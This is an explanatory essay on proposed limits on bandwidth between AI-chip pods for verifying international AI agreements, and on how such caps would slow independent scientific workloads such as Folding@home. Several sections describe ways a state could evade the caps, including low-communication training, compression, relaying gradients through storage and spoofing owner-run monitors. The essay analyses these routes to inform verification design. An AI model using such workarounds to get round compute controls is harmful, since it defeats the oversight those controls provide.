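# Loosely coupled and embarrassingly parallel workloads under limits on AI chip interconnects

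## Independent tasks and proposed limits on links between AI chips

An embarrassingly parallel job is a computing job that splits into tasks that don't need to communicate with one another while they run. Much scientific and commercial computing has this form, from rendering the frames of a film to running one simulation under thousands of different settings. These jobs matter to AI governance because one proposal for enforcing international agreements on AI would keep data-centre chips in small groups, with only low-bandwidth connections between the groups. That would make it impractical to train a large AI model across many groups. A common argument is that the limit would do little harm to independent tasks, because they don't exchange data with one another. Whether this is true depends on how much data those tasks read and write, and on which data count towards the limit.

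Marking exam papers is embarrassingly parallel. Twenty teachers can each take a pile home, and none of them needs to hear from the others until the marks come in. Adding up the marks at the end is a reduction, a step that combines the results of many tasks into one. Handing out the piles beforehand corresponds to staging, which in computing means copying input data to storage beside the processors before the computation starts. (The piles still have to travel, and they may be heavy. Much of the difficulty with the argument lies there.)

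A loosely coupled job is one whose tasks exchange data rarely or in small amounts. Embarrassingly parallel jobs are the extreme case, with tasks that exchange almost no data or none at all. In a tightly coupled job, the processors must exchange data at every step and none can start the next step until all are ready, so a slow network leaves them idle.

High-performance computing aims to finish a single large job fast, which is why supercomputers have expensive networks, while high-throughput computing aims to finish as many tasks as possible over weeks or months. Someone running 50,000 independent simulations hardly cares if one of them takes an extra hour, and machines on an ordinary network are often good enough for the work.

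### Why training needs fast links and serving users does not

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips and its own portions of text. After each portion, a copy computes a gradient for every parameter, a number giving the direction and size of the change that would have improved its predictions. The copies then average their gradients and all apply the same change, which keeps them from becoming different models. Because there are as many gradients as parameters, each copy has to send and receive roughly a whole model's worth of data every few seconds.

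In inference, copies of a model answer users' requests. Each copy takes text in and sends text out, and needs nothing from the other copies. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) give rough estimates of the bandwidth that training and inference need for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Training produces about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step, so with a step every ten seconds or so, it needs on the order of 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving users needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, if each chip handles 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and each token takes two bytes. Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth.

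Inference is embarrassingly parallel across groups of chips, but the chips within each group exchange data constantly, because a large model does not fit on one chip and they have to share the work of each token. The proposals therefore define a pod, a group of chips with fast links among themselves, and restrict only what crosses its boundary.

Independent scientific tasks resemble inference in this respect, which makes the argument about them plausible. But text inference is an unusually favourable case, because a few bytes of text require an enormous amount of arithmetic. Few other workloads read so little data for the computing they do.

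### The export-rule precedent and the fixed set

Regulators have used link speed as a legal test before, though for selling chips rather than running them. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a licence to ship a chip to China if its total transfer rate, in and out, was at least 600 gigabytes per second and its processing score was at least 4,800. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation, so 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second are enough. The transfer rate excluded traffic to the chip's volatile memory but did not distinguish links to other AI chips from other links.

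The transfer-rate test lasted about a year. In its October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the paragraph containing it with criteria based on total processing performance and performance density, which relates performance to the area of the chip. The bureau told a commenter who had asked how to calculate the transfer rate that it "retains this parameter", but the new criteria in the same document contain no transfer rate, and they are the better guide to what changed. The bureau's stated reason for the revision was that some chips outside the 2022 control could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. A powerful chip with somewhat slower links would have been one way to stay outside. The test is a weak precedent for interconnect caps, because the government that wrote it into law soon replaced it with measures based on processing power.

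An interconnect cap (any rule or device that limits the bandwidth between pods or chips) would work on chips already in use. One version would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second between chips outside a pre-authorised pod. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible mechanisms, traces this version to a request for comment by the same US bureau. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues developed a related idea, the "fixed set", in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pod assembled by a manufacturer or operator, in which each chip may connect at high bandwidth only with the others in the pod. Communication with anything outside is severely limited. A hardware root of trust, meaning a tamper-resistant component used to verify the rest, checks that nobody has altered the firmware or added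 chips, and can disable the pod if somebody has.

Chips in large clusters fail often enough that owners need to swap them, which is awkward if the set of chips is permanently fixed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has yet built the enforced slow boundary around a pod, although Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already has the fast links for inside the pod.

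### How one proposal arrives at one megabit per second

The fixed set does not specify the size of the pod or the speed of its outside connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a pod of 128 H100 chips with an outside connection of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction. It also drops the fixed set's requirement that the limit be built into the chip. Instead, special networking equipment would have a physical switch between a slow setting and a normal one, and inspectors and security cameras would check its position. Operators could then retrofit the scheme to chips they already own.

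The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters whose developers published unusually detailed figures. Each copy of the model occupied 128 chips during most of its training, so the calculation uses pods of that size. A full set of gradients, at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes, and a training step lasted 6.2 seconds. Dividing the size by the time gives 131 gigabytes per second each way.

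That figure describes ordinary training, but a state trying to evade a treaty would not train that way. It could have each pod take many steps between synchronisations and compress the data the pods then exchange. For less frequent synchronisation, Scher and Thiergart cite experiments with DiLoCo, in which a model of 150 million parameters performed about as well as under normal training while synchronising 500 times less often. In a follow-up at 1.1 billion parameters, taking 125 steps between synchronisations reduced performance slightly, and taking 500 reduced it more. For compression, they cite a method that shrank gradients 117-fold without hurting performance, though this was in fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model), not training from scratch. They assume a 100-fold reduction from each method and multiply the two, which lowers the requirement to 8.1 gigabytes every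 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second. They rightly call this adjustment rough and a large source of error, since none of those experiments combined the two methods on a model of this size.

Inference, by contrast, moves little data in or out of a pod. The Llama developers reported about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 chips when the model processes its input, which scales to 40,000 on 128 chips. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so each token can be identified with 17 bits, and the pod must receive 85 kilobytes per second. Generating output is slower and needs only about 17 kilobytes per second.

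The limit has to fall between 85 kilobytes and 13.1 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart want evasive training to take about 100 times as long as without the limit, and a hundredth of 13.1 megabytes per second is 131 kilobytes per second, or about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s). They also consider an evader who splits the model by layers, with each pod computing a few layers and passing intermediate results to the next. At 1 Mb/s, this chain could process 12.5 tokens per second. Even with another hundredfold improvement, it would run about 2,000 times slower than the original Llama training.

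By the same numbers, the US idea of a limit of 1 gigabyte per second looks loose. Applied to a whole 128-chip pod, the limit would slow ordinary training of this model more than a hundredfold, but it would allow about 76 times the bandwidth that low-communication training needs.

The tighter limit could instead be too strict for inference. It is less than 1.5 times the bandwidth inference needed at 2024 throughput, and throughput has risen since. The estimate above for DeepSeek-R1, 1.4 megabytes per second for 72 chips, is eleven times the proposed limit. Compression could bring that traffic under the limit. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably compress tokens to less than one bit each, and at one bit the same traffic would be 90 kilobytes per second. Still, a fixed limit would quickly become outdated, and they present theirs as an illustration that regulators would have to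 revise with advice from AI developers.

The paper points out that the limit would also delay loading a model into a pod, which has to happen before the pod can serve users. Llama's parameters take up 810 gigabytes, the same as its gradients, so loading them at 125 kilobytes per second would take about 75 days. The paper proposes opening the switch to full speed at intervals, for example once every 48 hours. This part of the calculation matters most for work outside AI, because a limit on bytes per second applies to all data. A job that starts by reading a large input file is in the same position as a pod waiting for its model, however independent the job's tasks are.

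### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on real hardware in July 2026, under Scher's supervision, so their work develops the proposal more than it independently checks it. They rented two nodes (single servers), each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each node counted the bytes that passed and reported the count every 15 seconds. Based on the results, they suggest a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second between nodes and an alert when a node sends more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

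Training was easy to distinguish from text inference. Training two models, one of them an 8-billion-parameter Llama, produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the nodes, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which triggered the alert. A hard limit would have been less effective here than the alert. At 1 megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes take a little over a day to move, which would delay someone training a small model but not stop them. The scheme's effectiveness depends on the size of the models it targets.

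They also tested whether image and video generation might need more bandwidth than a cap allows, a concern raised in the earlier report. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. Video produced less traffic because each clip takes so much computing that the bursts are far apart. Both fit under 1 megabyte per second. The image peaks would exceed Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 kilobytes per second, and they came from a tiny installation. Whether a workload fits under a cap, including scientific work, depends on how much data it moves for each second of computing.

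The three published limits differ by a factor of 8,000 and apply to groups of different sizes. The table adds calculations of each chip's share of the limit and the time needed to move the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Limit | Group it applies to | Share per chip | Time to move 810 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | Pre-authorised pod | Depends on pod size | 13.5 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | Node of 2 A100 chips | 500 KB/s | 9.4 days |
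| 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) | Pod of 128 H100 chips | About 1 KB/s | 75 days |

The hourly alert is stricter than the per-second limit for steady traffic. Two gigabytes an hour averages about 560 kilobytes per second, so a job running steadily at the permitted 1 megabyte per second would trigger the alert after 33 minutes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitoring software runs on the owner's own machines, and they call it trivially spoofable. They also acknowledge that tests on four chips and small models are weak evidence about a production cluster, and that they did not test non-AI uses of the chips, "such as weather simulation". Weather simulation would have been a poor stand-in for independent tasks, because neighbouring regions of the atmosphere affect each other at every step, which makes a single forecast tightly coupled. The prototype provides no measurements for film frames,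 genomes or parameter sweeps, so the effect of a cap on them has to be inferred from what is known about their data traffic.

### What a cap counts

Two caps set at the same level can have very different effects, depending on which traffic they count. A chip-link cap counts only traffic between chips in different pods, not storage traffic. An embarrassingly parallel job sends no traffic between chips in different pods, so even a chip-link cap of zero would not slow it. An all-traffic cap counts everything that crosses the pod boundary, including input files and results, so it could slow the job even though its tasks are independent.

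The US idea of 1 gigabyte per second appears to be a chip-link cap, since it concerns communication between chips. The two more detailed designs, as described, are all-traffic caps. Scher and Thiergart require that a pod communicate only through the throttled channel, and suggest enclosing it in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals, to guard against hidden transmitters. The prototype counts every byte on the main network connection, and loading a model pushed the count over the limit.

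If storage traffic were exempt from the cap, one pod could write its gradients to a file server and another could read them there, with no direct link between chips. Scher and Thiergart's model of low-communication training assumes something close to this, with a central server outside the controlled pods holding the shared copy of the model. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar workaround inside a server, where data passes from one AI chip to others through the host CPU (the server's general-purpose processor). The version of the cap that restricts scientific computing least is therefore also the easiest to evade, and a government that distrusts its treaty partner will tend to prefer the stricter version, which counts storage traffic. Exemptions and scheduled transfer windows can make that version less restrictive, but they weaken security somewhat.

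A cluster-size cap limits the number of chips in one installation, whatever the bandwidth between them. One way to impose it is the "adjustable cap" that O'Gara and colleagues describe alongside the fixed set. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip before exchanging data with it, and refuses new partners once it has reached its permitted number. A regulator can raise or lower that number. Such a rule should hinder independent tasks little, since their owner can divide them among several smaller sites, though each site may need its own copy of any shared data.

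US export law already has a definition similar to the cluster-size cap. It defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing capacity, or 200 of single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said this was meant to cover thousands of cores in one location on a high-speed interconnect, and not computers linked over long distances through the internet. The definition triggers licence requirements and does not limit bandwidth, but it shows that US regulators already distinguish closely coupled machines from scattered ones.

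### Which hardware the proposals cover

Much independent computing would fall outside all of these caps because it runs on chips they would not cover. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to name certain products as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls do. Under the 2023 criteria for those controls, the main threshold is a processing score of 4,800, which most CPUs do not reach. Lower thresholds apply to dense data-centre chips, but chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800. This exempts most graphics processors (GPUs) in home computers, though not the most powerful ones.

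O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and infer that rules aimed at these chips can probably leave other activities nearly unaffected. The percentage supports this inference less than it appears to, because it also counts chips like those in cars and washing machines, almost none of which could run a simulation. The relevant figure is the share of scientific and commercial computing done on data-centre GPUs, which is much larger.

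Scher and Thiergart would like to exempt sites with few AI chips from inspection, but they conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres, because several installations of perhaps 5,000 chips might train a large model together. Gaming chips raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since some buyers have already connected large numbers of them to train AI models, against Nvidia's terms of service.

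The physical location of a limit also determines which workloads it affects. A restriction inside the AI chip affects only jobs that use that chip, while one in a network switch affects everything connected to the switch, including CPU servers that no agreement was meant to cover. O'Gara and colleagues' open research questions include how to enforce limits through networking equipment without undesired effects on the other work that passes through it.

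## Calculating whether a bandwidth limit slows a job

Data crosses a pod's boundary for three reasons. Tasks in different pods may exchange data while they run. Each task may read its own input from outside storage and write its results back there. The pod also has to load, once, whatever its tasks share, such as the program and any reference data. An embarrassingly parallel job has no traffic between tasks but can still have the other two kinds, so under a cap on all traffic its speed depends on how much data it moves and how long it computes.

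Storage traffic can be divided into three kinds. In *Pipeline and Batch Sharing in Grid Workloads*, Thain, Bent and colleagues recorded every file access by six scientific programs that researchers run in large batches of independent tasks. "Endpoint" traffic is a task's own input and final output, which has to travel between the task and a central site however the owner arranges the system. "Batch-shared" traffic is input that every task in the batch reads. "Pipeline-shared" traffic is intermediate files that one stage of a task writes and a later stage reads. Shared input needs to enter a pod only once, and intermediate files never need to leave it, but a program written for a single workstation will fetch everything from a distant server every time. In five of the six programs, endpoint traffic was a small part of the total.

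### The formula

Suppose a pod has N chips, and each task occupies one chip for a time T and moves d bytes across the boundary. The pod finishes N / T tasks per second, so it needs a bandwidth of

N × d / T.

If the limit B is at least this high, the job runs at full speed. If B is lower, the pod can finish only B / d tasks per second, and its chips are busy for a share of the time equal to

B × T / (N × d).

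If a cap applies to each direction separately, as Scher and Thiergart's does, d is the larger of a task's input and output. If it counts both directions together, d is the sum of the two.

Scher and Thiergart calculated a limit of 125 kilobytes per second for a pod of 128 chips. If each chip runs four-hour tasks, the pod finishes one task every 112.5 seconds on average when bandwidth doesn't slow it. If each task moves 10 megabytes, the pod needs about 89 kilobytes per second, which is within the limit. If the tasks are just as independent but each moves 1 gigabyte, the pod needs 8.9 megabytes per second, 71 times the limit. Each gigabyte then takes 8,000 seconds to cross the pod's boundary, so the pod finishes a task about every 2.2 hours. Its chips are busy 1.4% of the time and together do the work of 1.8 fully used chips.

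*Bandwidth-Centric Allocation of Independent Tasks on Heterogeneous Platforms* generalizes this result to equal-sized tasks shared among computers that differ in speed and connection. The paper shows that every computer stays busy if there is enough bandwidth, and that otherwise the best policy is to send tasks only to computers with fast connections, even if others compute faster. In the pod above, where all the chips are alike, the owner could send tasks to just two of them and switch off the other 126 without losing any output.

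The formula assumes that transfers overlap with computing, so that the next task's input arrives while the current task runs. This requires storage for inputs that arrive early. *Revisiting Matrix Product on Master-Worker Platforms* gives an example in which a fast processor needs room for as many as 20 blocks of data to stay busy while a single block travels to another processor. The paper's steady-state calculation, which resembles the one here, is therefore an upper bound on performance. For four-hour tasks with 10 megabytes of input, the storage needed is trivial, and the only noticeable loss comes at the start. If all 128 chips begin without input data, the first round of inputs takes 2.8 hours to arrive.

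The limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest is for a node, and many data-centre nodes have eight chips, not the two in their tests. Eight chips running the 1-gigabyte tasks need about 556 kilobytes per second, which fits. (It is also exactly 2 gigabytes an hour, so if all of the data were output the node would sit right at the threshold of their hourly alert.)

### Daily data budgets

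A job is often easier to compare with a daily data allowance than with a rate. If the cap limits each direction separately, the figures below apply to each direction.

| | 128-chip pod at 125 KB/s | Eight-chip node at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Data per day, whole group | 10.8 GB | 86.4 GB |
| Data per day, each chip | 84 MB | 10.8 GB |
| Most that a four-hour task can move at full speed | 14 MB | 1.8 GB |
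| Chip time needed for each gigabyte moved | 11.9 days | 2.2 hours |

The node's limit is eight times the pod's, and one-sixteenth as many chips share it, so each chip can move 128 times as much data. An owner therefore needs to know a proposed limit's group size as well as its bandwidth.

### What changes the answer

If tasks share input, keeping a local copy of it can determine whether the limit slows the job. Suppose 990 megabytes of each 1-gigabyte input are a reference file that every task reads, and only 10 megabytes are new. A pod that fetches the whole input for every task is busy 1.4% of the time. A pod that keeps a copy of the reference file takes 2.2 hours to load it and then needs 89 kilobytes per second, which is under the limit. In general, if n tasks share S bytes and each has u bytes of its own, the pod must fetch S + n × u bytes with a local copy and n × (S + u) without one.

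Keeping intermediate files inside the boundary can make as large a difference, if the pod has disks to hold them. The table estimates both effects together by scaling up measurements by Thain and colleagues from one processor to a pod of 128. It first assumes that all traffic crosses the boundary, then that only endpoint traffic does, and counts both directions in each case. The processors date from the early 2000s.

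| Program | Run time | All traffic | Endpoint traffic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST (searches genetic databases) | 4.4 minutes | 160 MB/s | 58 KB/s |
| AMANDA (simulates a neutrino detector) | 1.9 hours | 15 MB/s | 98 KB/s |
| Nautilus (simulates molecules) | 4.1 hours | 7 MB/s | 123 KB/s |
| IBIS (simulates the Earth's climate) | 24 hours | 490 KB/s | 260 KB/s |
| Hartree-Fock (calculates chemical bonds) | 10 minutes | 965 MB/s | 410 KB/s |
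| CMS (simulates a particle detector) | 4.3 hours | 31 MB/s | 520 KB/s |

If all traffic crosses the limited link, none of the six workloads fits under 125 kilobytes per second. If only endpoint traffic crosses it, three fit, one of them barely, and the other three need two to four times the limit. An eight-processor node limited to 1 megabyte per second would need a sixteenth of each figure, so all six would fit easily if the shared and intermediate files stayed inside the node.

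Keeping files inside takes some care because, as Thain and colleagues point out, researchers sometimes need the intermediate files for debugging or archiving, and shared input may change while a batch is running. Copying whole data sets in advance can also waste bandwidth. BLAST, for example, read less than 60% of the data in the files it opened. Software can handle much of this. *Explicit Control in a Batch-Aware Distributed File System* (Bent, Thain and colleagues, 2004) describes a file system for running data-heavy batches on remote clusters, in which the scheduler controls what each site caches and copies.

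Local disks would also let a pod use scheduled transfer windows. In 48 hours, 128 chips complete 1,536 four-hour tasks, which need about 1.5 terabytes of data at 1 gigabyte each. Under the cap, this data would take 142 days to arrive. If inspectors opened the switch to full speed once every 48 hours, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for loading models, a link of 400 gigabits per second could deliver it all in about half a minute. The pod would need enough disk space to hold the data, and researchers might have to wait up to two days for large results.

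Longer tasks help only if their data doesn't grow with them. A task that moves 1 gigabyte would have to run for about 284 hours to fit under the pod's limit. Joining 71 four-hour tasks into one doesn't help if the combined task has to move 71 gigabytes. Faster chips make the limit harder to meet, because they shorten T while d stays the same. The 10-megabyte job that fits today would need 178 kilobytes per second on chips twice as fast, which is over the limit. The three programs in the table that fit would also exceed the limit on processors a few times faster. However, scientists often use extra speed for finer resolution or more repetitions, so tasks tend to grow as hardware gets faster, and their data may or may not grow in proportion.

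Compression divides d by the compression ratio. The 1-gigabyte tasks would need a ratio of 71, which is unlikely for scientific data that must be preserved exactly. Compression is more useful for jobs near the limit, such as the particle-detector simulation above, which needs a ratio of a little over four.

A final reduction can cut the output much further. Suppose each of the 128 tasks produces a 1-gigabyte grid of numbers, and the researcher needs only the sum. The chips can add up their grids over the fast links inside the pod and send out one gigabyte every four hours, or about 69 kilobytes per second. This works for sums, averages and counts, but not if the researcher needs every result separately. It also makes verification harder, because training uses reductions too, to average gradients. A verifier who only counts bytes can't tell whether a pod that periodically sends out a large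 block of combined numbers is estimating a risk or training a model.

### Gray's argument about distant computers

People were comparing computing with data movement before anyone proposed limits on AI chips. In *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003), Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, asked when it is economical to send a job to a distant machine. At the time, enthusiasts for "grid computing" hoped to use idle computers all over the internet. Gray concluded that sending a job away is economical only if it does a great deal of computing for each byte it sends or receives.

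Gray worked it out from prices. One dollar bought roughly 1 gigabyte of traffic over a wide-area network (one that links distant sites) or 10 trillion processor instructions, so sending data cost as much as computing on it when a job performed 10,000 instructions per byte. He thought outsourcing became really attractive only at about 30,000, and in his conclusion he set the bar at 100,000 instructions per byte, or a day of processor time per gigabyte. His conversions into time are loose. He equates the break-even point with a minute of computing per megabyte, or 17 hours per gigabyte, so a tenfold difference in instructions becomes a difference of only 17 hours versus 24. He warns that his numbers are good only to within a factor of three.

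On this account, the ideal job for a distant machine has tiny inputs and outputs, needs no database and computes for a long time. Gray's example is SETI@home, in which volunteers' home computers searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Each computer worked for 12 hours on half a megabyte of data. At his prices, that is about $1.50 of computing and a twentieth of a cent of network traffic. Web servers, mail servers and most data processing fell far short of the threshold, so he advised putting their computation near the data. *Petascale Computational Systems* later repeated the rule of 100,000 instructions per byte and said that data-analysis jobs rarely meet it.

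Searching genetic databases was a borderline case. The databases were around 40 or 50 gigabytes and most searches took only minutes, so sending out a database for a single search was not worthwhile. Gray recommended dedicated servers that each hold a copy and use it to answer many people's queries, as in the reuse described above.

Another of his cases shows that a job can have little outside traffic even if its parts are not independent. A simulation of a crack spreading through a solid object took in 100 megabytes, put out 10 gigabytes and used more than seven processor-years. It performed over a million instructions per byte, well above his threshold, but its processors exchanged so much data with one another that it had to run on a tightly connected cluster. On 128 processors of that period, it would have taken about 20 days and sent out 6 kilobytes per second on average. A pod is also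 a tightly connected cluster, so a tightly coupled job that fits inside one can run unhindered under a strict cap.

A job can also pass Gray's test but exceed the bandwidth limit. Gray considered film rendering a good candidate for distant machines, and described a task that receives 50 megabytes, computes for ten hours and returns a 200-megabyte image. A pod running 128 of these tasks at once would need to send 711 kilobytes per second, nearly six times the limit of 125.

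Gray's threshold of one day of computing per gigabyte falls between the requirements of the two caps, which are 2.2 hours of chip time per gigabyte under the node limit and 11.9 days under the pod limit. Comparing times understates how demanding the caps are, because an AI chip does far more in a day than a processor from 2003. To stay fully busy, a chip capable of 300 trillion operations per second, the level at which the 2022 export rule applied, would have to perform about 2.4 billion operations per byte under the node limit and about 300 billion under the pod limit. Few programs other than AI models come near a chip's peak speed, so real requirements would be lower, but still far above 100,000 operations per byte.

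### How prices have moved since 2003

Gray said his analysis would fail if telecommunications prices fell faster than computing prices. At first, computing prices fell faster. Redmond Magazine's *Cloud vs WAN Costs* (2011) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, redid his numbers in 2009 and found that wide-area bandwidth had become 2.7 times cheaper since 2003 and computing 16 times cheaper.

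Wholesale bandwidth has since become much cheaper. Gray assumed $100 a month for each megabit per second. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a lowest price of 3 cents, about 3,300 times less, for the largest buyers in the most competitive cities. The price of computing seems to have fallen further. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits). That is more than 40,000 times the figure for Gray's $2,000 processor, which comes to about 32 million per dollar at one 32-bit operation per cycle. The comparison is crude because it sets the peak speed of specialised chips against a general-purpose processor, and it overstates the gain for software that can't use such chips.

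Boudreau found that prices for 100-gigabit connections in major cities fell 17% a year between 2023 and 2026, so a dollar bought about 20% more bandwidth each year. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chip performance a dollar bought grew 49% a year over nearly the same period. The case for Gray's advice to keep computation near the data has, if anything, become stronger for work that runs well on those chips.

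Cloud customers pay much higher retail prices. Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026) lists 9 cents per gigabyte for data leaving Amazon's cloud for the internet, with discounts for large volumes, and no charge for data coming in. The outbound price is only about 11 times cheaper than Gray's dollar, and roughly a thousand times the cheapest wholesale rate on a fully used line. This pricing favours jobs that receive a lot of data and send little, but a cap that restricts both directions equally would remove that advantage.

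These price cuts wouldn't help the owner of a capped pod, who can't buy more bandwidth at any price and whose chips sit idle instead. The value of that chip time can be expressed in dollars per gigabyte and compared with Gray's figure of $1. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. If the chip lasts four years, an hour of its time costs about 74 cents, excluding electricity and the rest of the server. When bandwidth limits a job, each gigabyte that crosses the boundary of a 128-chip pod takes 284 chip-hours, worth about $210. For an eight-chip node limited to 1 megabyte per second, the figure is about $1.65.

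## Volunteer computing and Folding@home

In volunteer computing, privately owned computers download tasks over the internet, work on them independently and send back the results. Gray's example, SETI@home, was one such project. The largest has been Folding@home, which researchers at Stanford launched in October 2000 to simulate how proteins fold and move. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter et al., 2021) estimates that Folding@home, at its peak in spring 2020, had more computing power than the hundred fastest supercomputers combined. The volunteers' machines had ordinary internet connections to the project's servers and no links to one another.

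Folding@home is good evidence that a cap on links between chips would spare independent tasks. But its tasks now return so much data that the strictest of the proposed caps on all traffic would slow the same work in a data centre.

### One work unit from download to upload

A work unit is the piece of a simulation that one volunteer's machine receives. In August 2025, appepi, a volunteer in Sydney, posted the log of one unit on the project's forum under the title *12129 is cruel to small GPUs* because the unit was taking so long.

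The volunteer's software first contacts an assignment server, which directs it to a work server holding a research group's project. From there it downloads files that specify the atoms and the forces between them, the method for advancing time, and the current position and velocity of every atom. In appepi's case an Nvidia RTX 2060, an older gaming card, then advanced the simulation by five million steps. Each 1% took about ten minutes, so the whole unit needed around 17 hours of computing and covered about 10 nanoseconds of the protein's motion. The software saved 200 snapshots of the atoms' positions along the way, and a checkpoint after every 5%. (The checkpoints earned their keep, because the program crashed twice near the end and had to resume from the latest one.)

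Within a second of finishing a work unit, the software requested another from the assignment server. It then uploaded the finished unit's result, 247 megabytes, in about eight minutes, or roughly 500 kilobytes per second. One home connection in Sydney therefore carried data at four times the rate that Scher and Thiergart's limit would allow a pod of 128 chips.

The server builds the next unit from the final state of the last one and gives it to another machine. According to Folding@home's *How do you build an MSM using adaptive sampling?*, a "run" starts from one shape of the protein, and each "clone" within it gives the atoms a different initial push. Clones are independent, but each is a chain of "generations", sometimes hundreds of them, and no generation can start until the server has the previous one's results, so a slow volunteer delays the whole chain. To limit the delay, researchers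 set a timeout after which the server may give the unit to another volunteer. The sample project in Folding@home's *API* documentation sets it to one hour.

So the machines pass data to one another through files on a server. A cap on all traffic would apply to those file transfers, but a cap on links between chips would not.

### Replacing a long simulation with short ones

At the speed in appepi's log, one card would need about 195 years to simulate a millisecond, and many protein movements that interest biologists last a millisecond or longer. The traditional remedy is to divide the atoms among many processors, but that job is tightly coupled because atoms exert forces on their neighbours at every step. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (Larson, Snow and colleagues, 2009) describes the project's early years and the method that let it avoid this coupling.

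Their starting point is that a folding protein spends most of its time waiting for a chance fluctuation to push it over an energy barrier. If crossings happen at an average rate k, the waiting time for a single simulated protein has the probability density k exp(−kt). If M independent copies run at once, the waiting time until the first of them crosses has the density

Mk exp(−Mkt).

The first crossing therefore comes M times sooner on average. A wait of 30 years on one processor becomes about 10 days on 1,000, although each copy has simulated only a short stretch of time. If there are several barriers in a row, the researchers wait for the first copy to cross one, then restart all the copies from the shape that copy has reached.

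A Markov state model is a more general way to combine short simulations. Researchers sort all the snapshots into groups of similar shapes, called states, and count how often the simulations went from each state to each other state within a fixed interval. If c<sub>ij</sub> is the number of moves from state i to state j, and there are n states, Zimmerman and colleagues estimate the probability of that move as

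T<sub>ij</sub> = (c<sub>ij</sub> + 1/n) / Σ<sub>k</sub> (c<sub>ik</sub> + 1/n).

The added 1/n gives a move a nonzero probability even if it never occurred in a simulation. The long-run shares of time that the protein spends in each state, p, are then the shares that the table of probabilities, T, leaves unchanged, so p = pT.

Suppose a protein can be closed, half open or open. In each interval, a closed protein has a 1% chance of becoming half open, while a half-open one has a 9% chance of closing again and a 1% chance of opening fully. With these probabilities, a closed protein takes 1,100 intervals on average to open fully. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from simulations that each last only a few intervals, so no single simulation has to cover the whole movement.

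Short simulations that all start from the same shape mostly revisit the same states. Adaptive sampling deals with this by choosing new starting points between batches. Zimmerman and colleagues used a version called FAST on the coronavirus spike, the protein that the virus uses to attach to human cells. They ran 22 independent simulations of 40 nanoseconds each, built a Markov state model, and ranked its states by how far open the spike was and how much a new simulation from that state was likely to add. The next 22 simulations started from the top-ranked states. After 22 rounds, they took a varied set of shapes from the results and sent them to volunteers as starting points for over a millisecond of further simulation. The final model had 3,000 states.

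The first part of this work is loosely coupled, since each round depends on the results of the previous one, but tasks within a round don't exchange data. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the researchers didn't have to wait for volunteers between rounds.

Many short simulations can't always replace one long one. A Markov state model assumes that a protein's next move depends only on its present state, which can fail if the states are too coarse. The model also can't supply a route that no simulation has explored. And some researchers want one continuous trajectory, which can't be split into pieces that run at the same time because each piece starts where the last one ends. D. E. Shaw Research built Anton for that kind of work, a supercomputer whose specialised chips exchange data over their own fast network. Under any of the caps, such a simulation would have to fit inside one pod.

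### The 2020 peak and the project since

When the pandemic began, Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. Zimmerman and colleagues counted about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores running simulations at the peak. They estimated the total performance at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, which was five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer. They conservatively assumed that every device was slower than a card released before 2015. But they also raised the total by converting GPU operations into the larger number an ordinary processor would need for the same work. On their own assumptions, the devices actually performed about half as many operations.

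The simulations covered 0.1 seconds in total, as much as ten million units like appepi's. They showed the spike opening much wider than laboratory images had, which explained how antibodies could reach places that looked buried. They also revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in viral and human proteins where a drug might bind. Each machine contacted the servers only at the start and end of a unit, and these contacts were between tens of minutes and a few days apart.

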